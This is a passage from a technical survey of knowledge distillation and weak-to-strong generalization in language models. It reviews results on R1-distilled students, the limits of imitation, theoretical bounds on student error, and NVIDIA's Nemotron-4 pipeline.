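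The best-known case is R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It writes out a long chain of working before it answers, an ability DeepSeek developed largely through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then assembled about 800,000 demonstrations. About 600,000 contained reasoning, and for these DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. The rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek trained six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on this data using SFT alone.

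These are the percentages that the models answered correctly on AIME 2024 (a competition for American high-school students), MATH-500 (500 competition-style problems) and LiveCodeBench (programming):

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 74.6 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 7B trained on R1's answers | 55.5 | 92.8 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 32B after reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 40.2 |
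| Qwen 32B trained on R1's answers | 72.6 | 94.3 | 57.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 65.9 |

Style cannot explain these scores, because each problem has a checkable answer. The R1 students became more accurate on hard problems through imitation, so "style, not content" is wrong if it means that imitation can never do this. The result is consistent with Gudibande and colleagues' earlier finding that targeted imitation works, since three-quarters of DeepSeek's demonstrations targeted reasoning. DeepSeek reported the students' scores only on maths, science and code.

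Other results suggest that the improvement was narrow. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B*, a page of benchmark results, compares the 32-billion-parameter student with a frontier chatbot, Anthropic's model of October 2024. The student scored higher on a mock AIME (56% vs. 8%) and on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science (64% vs. 55%). It scored lower on LiveBench, a broader collection of tasks (46% vs. 59%), and on BALROG, a set of games (20% vs. 33%).

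Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, found a similar split within reasoning. They tested the six R1 students and the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models on arithmetic, logic and everyday judgement. Average accuracy was 90.0% for the R1 students and 85.7% for the others. The difference was 12.5 points on syllogisms but only 2.3 on everyday judgements about cause and effect, where three of the six R1 students did worse than their counterparts. The advantage was largest for the weakest models. It was 8.4 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter student and 1.1 for the 70-billion-parameter one, which had little room to improve.

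Very small student models can have trouble learning from a strong teacher's demonstrations. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer do not consistently benefit from long reasoning or from larger teachers, and learn better from shorter, simpler solutions. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes distilled models that imitate long reasoning but repeat themselves or keep re-examining their work, and so fail to give a final answer.

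The advice to improve base models has also held up reasonably well. DeepSeek's student models were built on much stronger bases than LLaMA, and two of the six were built on Qwen models already specialised in maths. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but going beyond current limits may still require more powerful base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Whether the students learned anything new

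One way to tell whether a student gained an ability or only uses an old one more reliably is to let the model try each problem many times. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The average pass@256 over a test therefore indicates what share of the problems the model can solve, including those it usually gets wrong.

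*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) finds that the 7-billion-parameter R1 student has a consistently higher pass@k than its base model, and attributes this to new reasoning patterns from the teacher. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, suspected that new knowledge was responsible instead. They had the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempt 7,500 maths problems 256 times each, and discarded those it never solved. A stronger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then wrote solutions to the remaining problems, and the researchers trained the base model on up to four correct solutions per problem. The student could learn a better way of working from these demonstrations, but they covered only problems it had already solved at least once.

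The student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but when both models had many attempts at each problem, the base model caught up and sometimes overtook it. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student kept its lead, solving 70.0% of the 2025 AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 56.7% for the base model. Kim and colleagues conclude that learning a teacher's reasoning patterns improves accuracy, but only new knowledge extends the range of problems a student can solve.

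The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. DeepSeek's student trained on 800,000 demonstrations from R1, and the comparison student on fewer than 30,000 from another teacher, so the amount of data or the choice of teacher might explain the difference. No one identified the new knowledge in DeepSeek's data, either. Still, the experiment suggests that much of distillation's effect is elicitation, at least when the data is limited. The small size of some reasoning datasets also suggests this. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) lists one with 1,000 examples and another with 817, which seems too few to teach much mathematics.

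Another experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that correct answers alone are not enough to improve a model much. Training the base model on its own correct solutions raised its test accuracy by only 0.8 points, to 63.4%. Training it on correct solutions from a version of itself trained with reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 74.2%, about the same as that teacher's. Both models had the same pretraining, so the base model probably learned a better method from the teacher's solutions and few new facts. "Format" is therefore an awkward label for what transfers, because a method of solving problems is part of how an answer is laid out but also determines whether the answer is right.

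Factual accuracy has not improved in the same way. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compares Qwen and Llama models distilled from R1 with instruction-tuned versions of the same models on three tests of truthfulness. It reports that the models trained on long reasoning hallucinate (present false statements as fact) markedly more. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) also finds that distillation alone introduces hallucinations.

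*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) found a trade-off similar to the 2023 result, in which the writing improved more than its accuracy. It compared two 8-billion-parameter teachers, a reasoning model and an ordinary instruction-tuned model, for students with fewer than a billion parameters. The reasoning model's students wrote better summaries, but on short articles 55% of their summaries were faithful to the source, compared with 74% for the other teacher's students. This is weak evidence, because there were only 22 short articles and the difference across all articles was not statistically significant.

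The later work extends the finding on targeted imitation and leaves the finding on broad imitation largely unchanged. It also shows that a student model can learn more from a strong teacher than how to write lists and sound authoritative.

### When the teacher is the weaker model

ChatGPT had more knowledge than the models that imitated it, which is the reverse of training a strong model on a weaker model's demonstrations. The result on format should still hold. LLaMA learned much of ChatGPT's layout and tone from 20 million tokens, and there is no obvious reason a stronger base model would need more data to learn those of a small chatbot.

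Broad imitation could not give LLaMA the knowledge it lacked, so perhaps weak demonstrations would not remove knowledge from a strong model either. The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts this, and Gudibande and colleagues interpret their results in much the same way. They describe fine-tuning as a lightweight way to train a model to extract its own knowledge, and suggest that developers may want to avoid imitating better models, since this can teach a student to guess. They add that imitation is highly effective for someone who has a powerful base model and wants to avoid the expense of having demonstrations written. If this view is right, a weak teacher might be good enough, provided that its demonstrations show the format.

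The experiment cannot establish this, because it measured only the net change in accuracy. A student's score after training is

score after = score before + gained − lost

where "gained" covers questions that the student newly gets right and "lost" covers those it newly gets wrong. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA after broad imitation, this gives 15 = 20 + gained − lost. The model therefore lost at least 5 points, and more if it gained anything. A strong teacher can offset some losses by supplying answers that the student lacked. A weak teacher has few such answers to supply, so any gains have to come mostly from elicitation, and the size of the losses matters much more. Gudibande and colleagues did not report losses separately, and their broad-imitation scores fell even though the teacher was better than the student.

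Fine-tuning can also suppress knowledge more easily than it adds it. To teach a model a thousand unrelated facts, the demonstrations have to include something about each one. But a single general habit, such as naming the first plausible candidate or stopping after two steps of working, can lower accuracy on a thousand facts the model already knows. So if a model learns new facts slowly, that is poor evidence that it will still answer correctly about the old ones.

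Such habits do transfer. Hu and colleagues found that the R1 students matched the overall distribution of their teacher's reasoning lengths, but matched it less closely on which problems got the most reasoning. The students used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as their ordinary counterparts. *ReJump* (2025) reports that distilled models explore, verify and overthink more than their base models. This helps on a number puzzle that rewards trying many combinations, but can reduce accuracy on MATH-500. If a strong model copied a weak teacher's short, shallow working just as readily, it could fail on problems it would otherwise solve, even if every demonstration were correct.

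Kim and colleagues' results give some idea of how much ability a student can lose even with a good teacher. Their base model solved 18 test problems between one and four times each in 256 attempts. The student trained on QwQ-32B's correct solutions never solved 7 of them. Chance accounts for some of this, since a model with a true success rate of 1 in 256 would fail 256 attempts in a row 37% of the time. But the student also dropped to four or fewer correct attempts on 10 of the 34 problems that the base model had solved 5 to 16 times, which is harder to explain by chance alone.

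The imitation study is also weak evidence about the effect of wrong demonstrations. ChatGPT made mistakes, but it could presumably answer most of the questions that LLaMA could, so its answers would seldom have contradicted something LLaMA had right. A weak teacher's answers would do this regularly. The closest evidence from distillation is *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which found that incorrect content in long reasoning demonstrations did little harm to performance, but that the structure of the reasoning was critical. Errors may therefore do limited harm when a demonstration is otherwise a good model of how to work through a problem. A weak teacher may be unable to write such a demonstration, in which case the student would learn from poor structure as well as wrong content.

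## What a strong model copies when it is trained on weak answers

Studies of imitation models measure what a student model gains from a stronger teacher. When the teacher is weaker, the training loss is a useful starting point because it determines how the student would behave with unlimited data and training.

### Where the loss leads

Suppose a teacher gives answer y to instruction x with probability q(y | x), and the student gives it with probability p(y | x). With enough demonstrations, the SFT loss on x approaches the cross-entropy of the two distributions:

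H(q, p) = −Σ q(y | x) log p(y | x) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The entropy H(q) depends only on the teacher. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the student gives every answer the same probability as the teacher does. If the teacher names the wrong year in 30% of its answers to a question, a student that minimizes the loss does too. The formula has no separate terms for format and content, because y includes layout, tone and facts.

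Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use this result in *Transcendence* to ask when a model can outperform the experts that produced its training data. If several experts contribute equally, the loss is lowest when the model matches the average of their distributions. A model that samples from this average gets the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. With a single expert, the model's score equals the expert's.

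A student can therefore beat its teacher only if part of this account doesn't hold. Training may stop before the student reaches the minimum, in which case what the student already knows affects the result. Or the developer may choose answers by some method other than sampling from the learned distribution.

Stopping training early can affect whether a student outperforms its teacher. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), language models trained on between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens of distillation data. Students larger than their teachers beat them only when the data was limited. With enough data, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. LIMA's training set had about 750,000 tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the smallest amount used in those experiments. Instruction tuning on that scale probably stops far short of a perfect copy, although many passes over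 a small set can still teach a model the particular errors in it.

Mathematical models show the same pattern. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study linear regression with a student that has the same capacity as its teacher and is trained to convergence. The student can still beat the teacher, but only with the right number of teacher-labelled examples. With too few it learns too little about the task, and with too many it copies the teacher's noise. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that a wide two-layer network can reduce its error to roughly the square of a narrower teacher's, so a tenfold drop in the teacher's error would mean about a hundredfold drop in the student's. The improvement depends on how long the student trains,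 and some training times give a smaller improvement or none.

### Random and systematic errors

The way a model picks its answers can also make it more accurate than its teacher. Suppose that on a question with four possible answers, a teacher gives the right one 40% of the time and each of the three wrong ones 20% of the time. A perfect copy of the teacher is also right 40% of the time if it samples its answers, but it is right every time if it always outputs its most likely answer.

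Now suppose the teacher is still right 40% of the time but gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. A perfect copy that outputs its most likely answer is then always wrong.

Between these extremes, developers control the choice with a setting called temperature, τ. In its usual form, the model gives answer y with probability

p_τ(y) = p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(y′)^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the distribution it learned. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest answers. These are the copy's chances of being right:

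| Temperature | Errors spread over three wrong answers | Errors all on one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling at a low enough temperature beats the best expert exactly when always choosing the most likely answer also beats the best expert. They also prove that low-temperature sampling beats a single expert that answers at random with some probability ρ and otherwise answers correctly. The teacher with spread-out errors is such an expert, with ρ = 0.8. It picks at random among the four answers 80% of the time and gives the right answer the other 20%, so it gives the right answer 40% of the time in total and each wrong answer 20%.

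A developer can't tell from average accuracy which kind of teacher they have. A teacher with 40% accuracy on a test might be reliably right on 40% of the questions and reliably wrong on the rest. A perfect copy of that teacher would score 40% at any temperature. In general, a perfect copy's score at low temperature depends on how often the teacher's most likely answer is right.

This gain also matters less than the example suggests. If the teacher is a language model, its developer can get the same improvement by lowering the teacher's temperature, without training a student. Doing so removes most of the random errors from the demonstrations, and the errors that remain are mostly systematic.

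A student trained on several teachers can be more accurate than any of them. Suppose one teacher always answers half the questions correctly, a second always answers the other half correctly, and each picks at random among four options on the rest. Each is right 62.5% of the time, and lowering the temperature doesn't help because all four options are equally likely on those remaining questions. A student trained on both learns to give the right answer a probability of 62.5% on every question and each wrong answer 12.5%. If it then chooses the most likely answer, it is right every time. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

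The researchers tested the idea by training small language models from scratch on records of online chess games. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of roughly 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not play better than the best players in its data. Its training games were less varied, which they suggest made the errors in those games less likely to cancel out.

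The improvement came mostly from a few positions where the choice of move mattered a lot. For the 1000-rated model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. These models had no pretraining on other text, so existing knowledge cannot explain the result. Zhang and colleagues say that they found a way to remove errors and found no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

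*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes removing errors, skill selection and skill generalization as three ways a model can surpass the sources of its data. In experiments with simulated experts, diverse data helped. A single weak chatbot provides much less diversity than a crowd of chess players.

### A mixture of concepts

The examples so far treat the student as a blank slate. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, give it prior knowledge. They model a strong language model as a mixture of concepts, such as different personas or ways of explaining things. The probability of an answer is

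P(y | prompt) = Σₖ P(y | x, k) · P(k | prompt)

where k is the concept and x the latest question. The concept is latent, meaning that an observer sees the answer but not which concept produced it. Training should move the student to one desired concept.

In one example, the desired concept is a pirate persona. The weak teacher is Falcon-7B, a small chatbot instructed to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it answers in a pirate's voice that it was John Wayne. The actor was Paul Newman, so the answer has the right concept but the wrong content.

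To get a theorem, Somerstep and colleagues simplify this a great deal. An instruction becomes a list of numbers x, and an answer becomes a single number. Each concept k is a list of coefficients βₖ, and the strong model's answer under that concept is the weighted sum βₖᵀx plus some noise. The original model uses concept k with probability αₖ, so its average behaviour is β₀ = Σ αₖβₖ. The teacher always uses the desired concept but has slightly wrong coefficients for it. Fine-tuning picks the coefficients β that minimise

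(1/n) Σ (y′ᵢ − βᵀxᵢ)² + (η/2) ‖β − β₀‖²

where y′ᵢ is the teacher's answer to question i. The first term rewards agreement with the teacher. The second is a penalty for moving away from the original model, with strength η. It stands in for the fact that fine-tuning is usually short or changes only some of a model's parameters.

The published definition has a minus sign before the penalty, which must be a misprint. A minus would reward the student for moving away from the original model, and with a large η the expression would have no minimum. The accompanying text describes shrinkage towards the original model, and the proof uses a plus.

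On average, the solution is a blend of teacher and original model, with weights 1/(1 + η) and η/(1 + η) once η is suitably scaled. Proposition 3.2 gives a lower bound on its expected error:

error ≥ [1/(1 + η)]² B_T + [η/(1 + η)]² B_O + [η/(1 + η)²] (1 − α)(1 − c)

B_T and B_O are the squared biases of the teacher and the original model, which measure how far each is from the desired behaviour on average. The number α is the weight the original model already gives to the desired concept, and c measures how well the teacher's coefficients for that concept match the correct ones.

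With no pull towards the original model (η = 0), the bound is B_T, so the student does no better than its teacher. With a very strong pull (η → ∞), the bound is B_O, and the student has learned nothing. With a moderate pull (η = 1), the bound is [B_T + B_O + (1 − α)(1 − c)]/4.

Suppose the original model splits its weight equally between the desired concept and one other, so α = 0.5 and B_O = 0.5. Let the teacher have c = 0.7 and B_T = 0.6. The bound and the student's actual squared bias are then:

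| Pull towards the original model | Lower bound | Actual squared bias |
|---|---|---|
| None (η = 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Moderate (η = 1) | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Very strong (η → ∞) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The middle row differs because the proof leaves out a factor of 2 in the last term. That term is never negative, so the bound is still true, only looser than necessary.

In this example, moderately weak training gives a better model than either the teacher or the original, though no value of η gets the squared bias below about 0.35. The proposition therefore proves that a blend of two biased models generally stays biased, however many demonstrations the developer collects, but not that weak demonstrations do harm. Somerstep and colleagues also consider a teacher whose answers are correct on average but noisy. With η = 0, the student's bias then disappears because random errors, unlike systematic ones,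 cancel out, as in the four-answer example. The student still needs more data than it would with good answers.

The linear model leaves out most of what makes text different from numbers. It has no tokens, and it can't represent a student learning a format that appears in every demonstration faster than facts that appear once. In this model, an error in one answer shifts the student's answers to every related input, whereas a chatbot that learns a false fact about a film may still answer correctly about everything else.

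More importantly, the theoretical model omits the case described by the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which tuning only selects a format. Such tuning would raise the weight on the pirate concept (changing the αₖ) and leave the strong model's knowledge alone (keeping the βₖ), so the student would end up with no bias. Fine-tuning in the theoretical model can't do this, because it adjusts one set of coefficients that combines concept and content. The proposition therefore assumes that the hypothesis is false as a description of fine-tuning and works out what follows. The paper's experiments, in which tuned chat models lost accuracy after training on weak answers, are better evidence that something like this happens.

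*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) uses the same framework to describe a procedure that avoids the bias. The procedure estimates the concepts and their weights separately, then combines the strong model's concepts with the weights found in the weak data. Somerstep and colleagues aim for a similar separation by having the strong model rewrite the weak answers before training.

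### Theories in which weak training helps

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a more hopeful result. They show that, under certain conditions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the trained student still differs from it by 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

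The proof is geometric. The functions that the student could learn form a region that contains the true function but not the teacher. Training moves the student to the point in the region closest to the teacher. If the region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, the lines from that closest point to the teacher and to the true function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By a version of Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the true function is then at least the student's error (its squared distance from the true function) plus the misfit (its squared distance from the teacher).

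The theorem requires the region to be convex and to contain the truth, or something close to it. The region is convex when a developer freezes a pretrained model and trains only a final linear layer. The theorem uses squared error, but Zeinalpour and Najafi note that later work extends it to a wider family of losses.

The result is consistent with Proposition 3.2, despite an apparent conflict. In Somerstep and colleagues' linear model, the student can learn the teacher's function exactly. If nothing keeps it close to the original model, it fits that function perfectly, so the misfit and the guaranteed gain are both zero. Under the misfit theorem, a student gains only because it cannot reproduce some of the teacher's errors. A linear layer on top of good representations might have this limitation, but a large language model is much less likely to have it when all of its parameters can change.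 *Distillation Scaling Laws* gives the same explanation for why its students ended up matching their teachers.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, locate the advantage in the student's starting point. In their model, the task is to find a direction v* in a space with many dimensions. The teacher has an imperfect version of this direction and labels examples with it. A student that starts from a random direction fails to find v* even with correct labels, if the task is hard enough. A pretrained student starts close to v*, in a region where each training step tends to pull it towards the truth despite the teacher's errors. After T steps, apart from a term that vanishes as the number of dimensions grows, its expected squared distance from the truth is at most

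rᵀ D₀ + (1 − rᵀ) D∞

where r is slightly less than 1. D₀ is a limit on the distance at the start, and D∞ is the level that the bound approaches as training goes on. Part of D∞ comes from the size of the training steps. The rest grows with the square of the teacher's bias, so a teacher with twice the bias contributes four times as much.

The theorem bounds the student's error but doesn't compare it with the teacher's, so that comparison comes from the simulations. Students that started near the truth quickly reached a lower error than their teacher's, and then levelled off. With much longer training, their error slowly rose back towards the teacher's. A student with a poor start never did better than its teacher.

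Yao and colleagues then tested real language models. The students were 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B, and the teachers were one-billion-parameter models from the same families. Early checkpoints did worse than their teachers, but later ones did better, by a margin that eventually stopped growing. This supports the idea that knowledge from pretraining can protect a student from weak labels. However, the experiments trained only a linear layer, to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer. That is close to the setting of the misfit theorem but very different from training a model to write long answers.

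### From single answers to long text

The result about the minimum of the loss applies to text of any length, since a whole demonstration is a long answer y. The other results apply less directly to full demonstrations.

Choosing the most likely answer works like a majority vote, which requires the same answer to appear more than once. Long answers are almost never identical, so the vote has to happen at each token or step. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the teacher has a 10% chance of making a random mistake at each one. Only 35% of its solutions will be free of mistakes, but the correct continuation is still the most likely one at every step. A perfect copy of the teacher that always chose the most likely continuation would therefore make no mistakes. But if the teacher always uses the wrong formula for one type of problem, the copy will use it too.

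This requires the student to recognise that steps in different texts are similar. The chess models had the same difficulty, because most positions after the opening occur only once in the data. Zhang and colleagues found signs that their models group similar positions together, which would let them apply what they learn from one game to another. A strong pretrained model should be much better at recognising similar steps in text.

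The misfit theorem relies on convexity, which doesn't hold when SFT changes the whole network. A strong model can easily write the sentences a weak one writes, but to copy a weak teacher's factual errors, it also has to predict which questions the teacher gets wrong and how. That is hard to learn from a few thousand demonstrations if the errors have no pattern. The theorem's assumption of a good starting point fits SFT best, since a strong base model usually has relevant knowledge before tuning.

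### Wrong numbers in sound reasoning

The experiment by Li and colleagues on long reasoning demonstrations separates some of these effects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a tuned model, on 4,618 correct maths solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then repeated the training with damaged versions of the solutions, or with the same number of solutions that reached a wrong answer. The teacher was better at maths than the student, so the experiment tests bad demonstrations and not weak teachers. These are average accuracies on four sets of maths problems:

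| Demonstrations | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original student) | 54.2% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5% |
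| All reasoning steps swapped for steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

Training the student on solutions that all ended in a wrong answer still improved it almost three-quarters as much as training it on correct ones. The published table lists the original student's average as 56.7%, but the student's four scores in the table average 54.2%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the content of individual steps hardly matters, but this is too strong, because the student's performance collapsed when all digits were random. The student did learn from the digits, perhaps by favouring whichever one appeared most often. When 70% of digits are replaced with a random digit from 0 to 9, the right digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong one only 7%. When all digits are random, each appears 10% of the time, so the demonstrations no longer favour the right one. The student's prior knowledge of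 arithmetic probably helped too, but it didn't prevent the collapse with fully random digits.

Every demonstration had a damaged structure, and the student copied the damage. After training on shuffled steps, over 92% of its responses began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

On some other tests, the teacher, QwQ, was weaker than the student. QwQ scored 19.1% on grade-school maths in several languages, compared with the student's 42.3%. After fine-tuning on 17,000 of QwQ's solutions, the student scored 33.0%, a drop of about 40% of the gap between them. But its MMLU score rose from 74.1% to 78.4%, even though QwQ scored only 71.2%. The student also lost accuracy on the multilingual test after training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the drop may be due more to the training data than to QwQ's weakness.

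Demonstrations with short working lowered scores more than those with wrong answers. When Li and colleagues trained the same student on brief solutions from a public collection, its average on the four maths sets fell from 54.2% to 43.8%, and its responses became about a quarter shorter. The student could already work through problems at greater length, and the training replaced that method with a worse one.

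## Base models that came out better than their weaker teachers

The student that lost accuracy after training on short maths solutions was already tuned. Results with base models are more encouraging. Several groups have trained strong base models on a weaker model's writing and produced models better than the teacher. The largest example comes from NVIDIA.

### Nemotron-4 340B

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a 340-billion-parameter base model and the assistant NVIDIA made from it. Language models wrote over 98% of the data used to turn the base model into the assistant. NVIDIA calls the procedure iterative weak-to-strong alignment, after the experiments of Burns and colleagues.

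The first teacher was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a much smaller tuned model from Mistral AI. Mixtral wrote requests on about 3,000 topics, and NVIDIA mixed these with requests from real users. Mixtral then wrote three-turn dialogues, alternating between user and assistant. It always output its most probable next token, so most of its remaining errors would be systematic.

While the 340B base model was still being pretrained, NVIDIA trained a checkpoint of it on this data, using SFT and then preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The resulting assistant outperformed Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, so NVIDIA used it to write the data for a second round and trained a later checkpoint on it. The students were base models in both rounds, although NVIDIA added a few question-and-answer examples to the last ninth of pretraining. The first checkpoint may predate those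 examples.

NVIDIA concludes that "the teacher model does not impose a ceiling on the student model". It describes the student's lead as significant but gives no scores for either intermediate assistant. The only stage-by-stage scores are for the final model:

| After training on | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code demonstrations | 6.79 | 72.2% | 77.6% | 46.4% |
| General demonstrations | 7.99 | 78.3% | 87.9% | 61.4% |
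| Preference pairs | 8.22 | 78.7% | 92.3% | 79.9% |

By this point a 340B assistant had replaced Mixtral as the teacher, so these scores don't measure the effect of Mixtral's answers. They do show that preference tuning can contribute a lot, since it added 18.5 points on IFEval. The assistant that beat Mixtral had also been preference-tuned, so the demonstrations it was trained on may explain only part of its improvement.

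NVIDIA compared its tuned model only with the teacher, not with the ceiling or the prompted baseline. The checkpoint already outperformed Mixtral's base model before any tuning, so with a good prompt such as URIAL, it might have beaten Mixtral without any training on Mixtral's answers.

NVIDIA's account of its data and training includes no run of the same checkpoint with a stronger teacher, so we can't tell how the student would have done with one. NVIDIA does state that better data produced a stronger assistant from the same base model. If so, Mixtral's weakness probably made the student weaker than it could have been, even though the student surpassed Mixtral.

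The student also learned from better answers than Mixtral usually gave. NVIDIA scored the dialogues with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, and discarded those below a threshold. For example, if a teacher answers 60% of requests well, and the filter keeps 90% of its good answers and 30% of its poor ones, good answers make up 82% of the training data.

NVIDIA built its reward model on the 340B base model, so knowledge from the student's own pretraining helped select the teacher's answers. The finished reward model presumably didn't exist when NVIDIA trained the first checkpoint, and the company doesn't specify which filter, if any, it used in that round.

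People supplied about 20,000 of Nemotron's training examples, half for SFT and half for the reward model and preference tuning. LIMA needed only 1,000 good demonstrations, so the 10,000 used for SFT might be enough to teach the format without Mixtral. NVIDIA also used existing datasets on science, finance and tables, and checked some preference pairs against known maths answers. Nemotron is good evidence that a developer can start with a weak teacher and end with a strong assistant, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the weak demonstrations.

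### A pilot study with GPT-2

Ye, Xiao and Hui (2025), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, tried to extend the work of Burns and colleagues to more realistic tasks. They used GPT-1 and the small and medium versions of GPT-2, which were released before instruction tuning became standard, so the students were base models. For each task, they fine-tuned a weaker model on correct data, had it label or write new examples, and fine-tuned a stronger model on that model's output.

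Only the toxicity task depends on free text. The teacher learned from harmless continuations of web sentences and then wrote its own for the student to train on. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the student's continuations. The safety and legal tasks required yes-or-no judgements. In the safety task, the models had to decide whether a request was unsafe, and in the legal task, whether an excerpt from a privacy policy was relevant to a question.

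| Measure | Weak teacher | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score (higher is better) | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 18% |
| Average toxicity (lower is better) | 0.259 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 63% |

On toxicity, 0.373 is the share of the gap that remains, although the published table labels it as the gap recovered. The legal results appear only in a chart, and Ye and colleagues describe them as another case of the student outperforming its teacher.

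They also tried combining the votes of several safety teachers and report a significant improvement, but the student's score rose only from 0.750 to 0.754. The share of the gap recovered fell slightly because the teacher improved more than the student.

The study compares each student with its teacher and its ceiling, but not with the base model. This matters most for toxicity, because GPT-2 might have been no more toxic before it trained on the weak model's text. Bland continuations also score well on the toxicity measure whether or not they make sense, so a student can do well by learning a mild tone, which is much closer to format than to knowledge.

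### Shopping, science experiments and household tasks

Ye and Hui also worked on a study with larger models and longer outputs, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In this study, models acted in three simulated environments: WebShop, an online shop; ScienceWorld, a text-based laboratory; and AlfWorld, a house with chores to do. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, including what the model observed, thought and did at each step.

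The weak model was Llama-2-7B trained on expert trajectories. It attempted each training task several times, and the environment scored each attempt. The researchers then merged the attempts into a tree, so that attempts with the same early actions shared a branch. For example, if two shopping attempts made the same search but then clicked on different products, only one of which met the customer's requirements, the tree would show that the click made the difference.

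They tried two ways of training the stronger model, Llama-2-13B, on this tree. One used preference pairs, each containing a better and a worse continuation from the same point. The other used a search method to find high-scoring paths through the tree, and then applied ordinary SFT to those paths. These are the average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model and training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | AlfWorld |
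|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong model, expert trajectories | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Strong model, pairs from weak trajectories | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Strong model, best weak paths | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Ceiling (expert trajectories, then preference pairs) | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

Training on the best paths recovered 88% of the gap on WebShop, 108% on ScienceWorld and 89% on AlfWorld. The paper's text gives a maximum of 39.4%, which doesn't match its table. The same method also outperformed expert training when the student was Llama-2-70B or Qwen2.5-14B.

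It is surprising that a weak teacher's student beat a model trained on expert demonstrations, but the scores for the teacher's attempts came from the environment rather than the teacher, and they were accurate. A model that completes 45% of household tasks in a single attempt would complete 97% at least once in six attempts if the attempts were independent and all tasks were equally hard. The real figure must be lower, but picking the best of several attempts still gives much better demonstrations than the teacher's average attempt. Open-ended questions have no comparable source of correct scores.

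One result fits the idea that copying a weak model too closely does harm. The preference method includes a penalty for moving away from the weak teacher. When Ye and colleagues raised the weight of this penalty from 0.1 to 0.5, the reward on ScienceWorld fell from 54.9 to 49.2, below the score from expert training alone.

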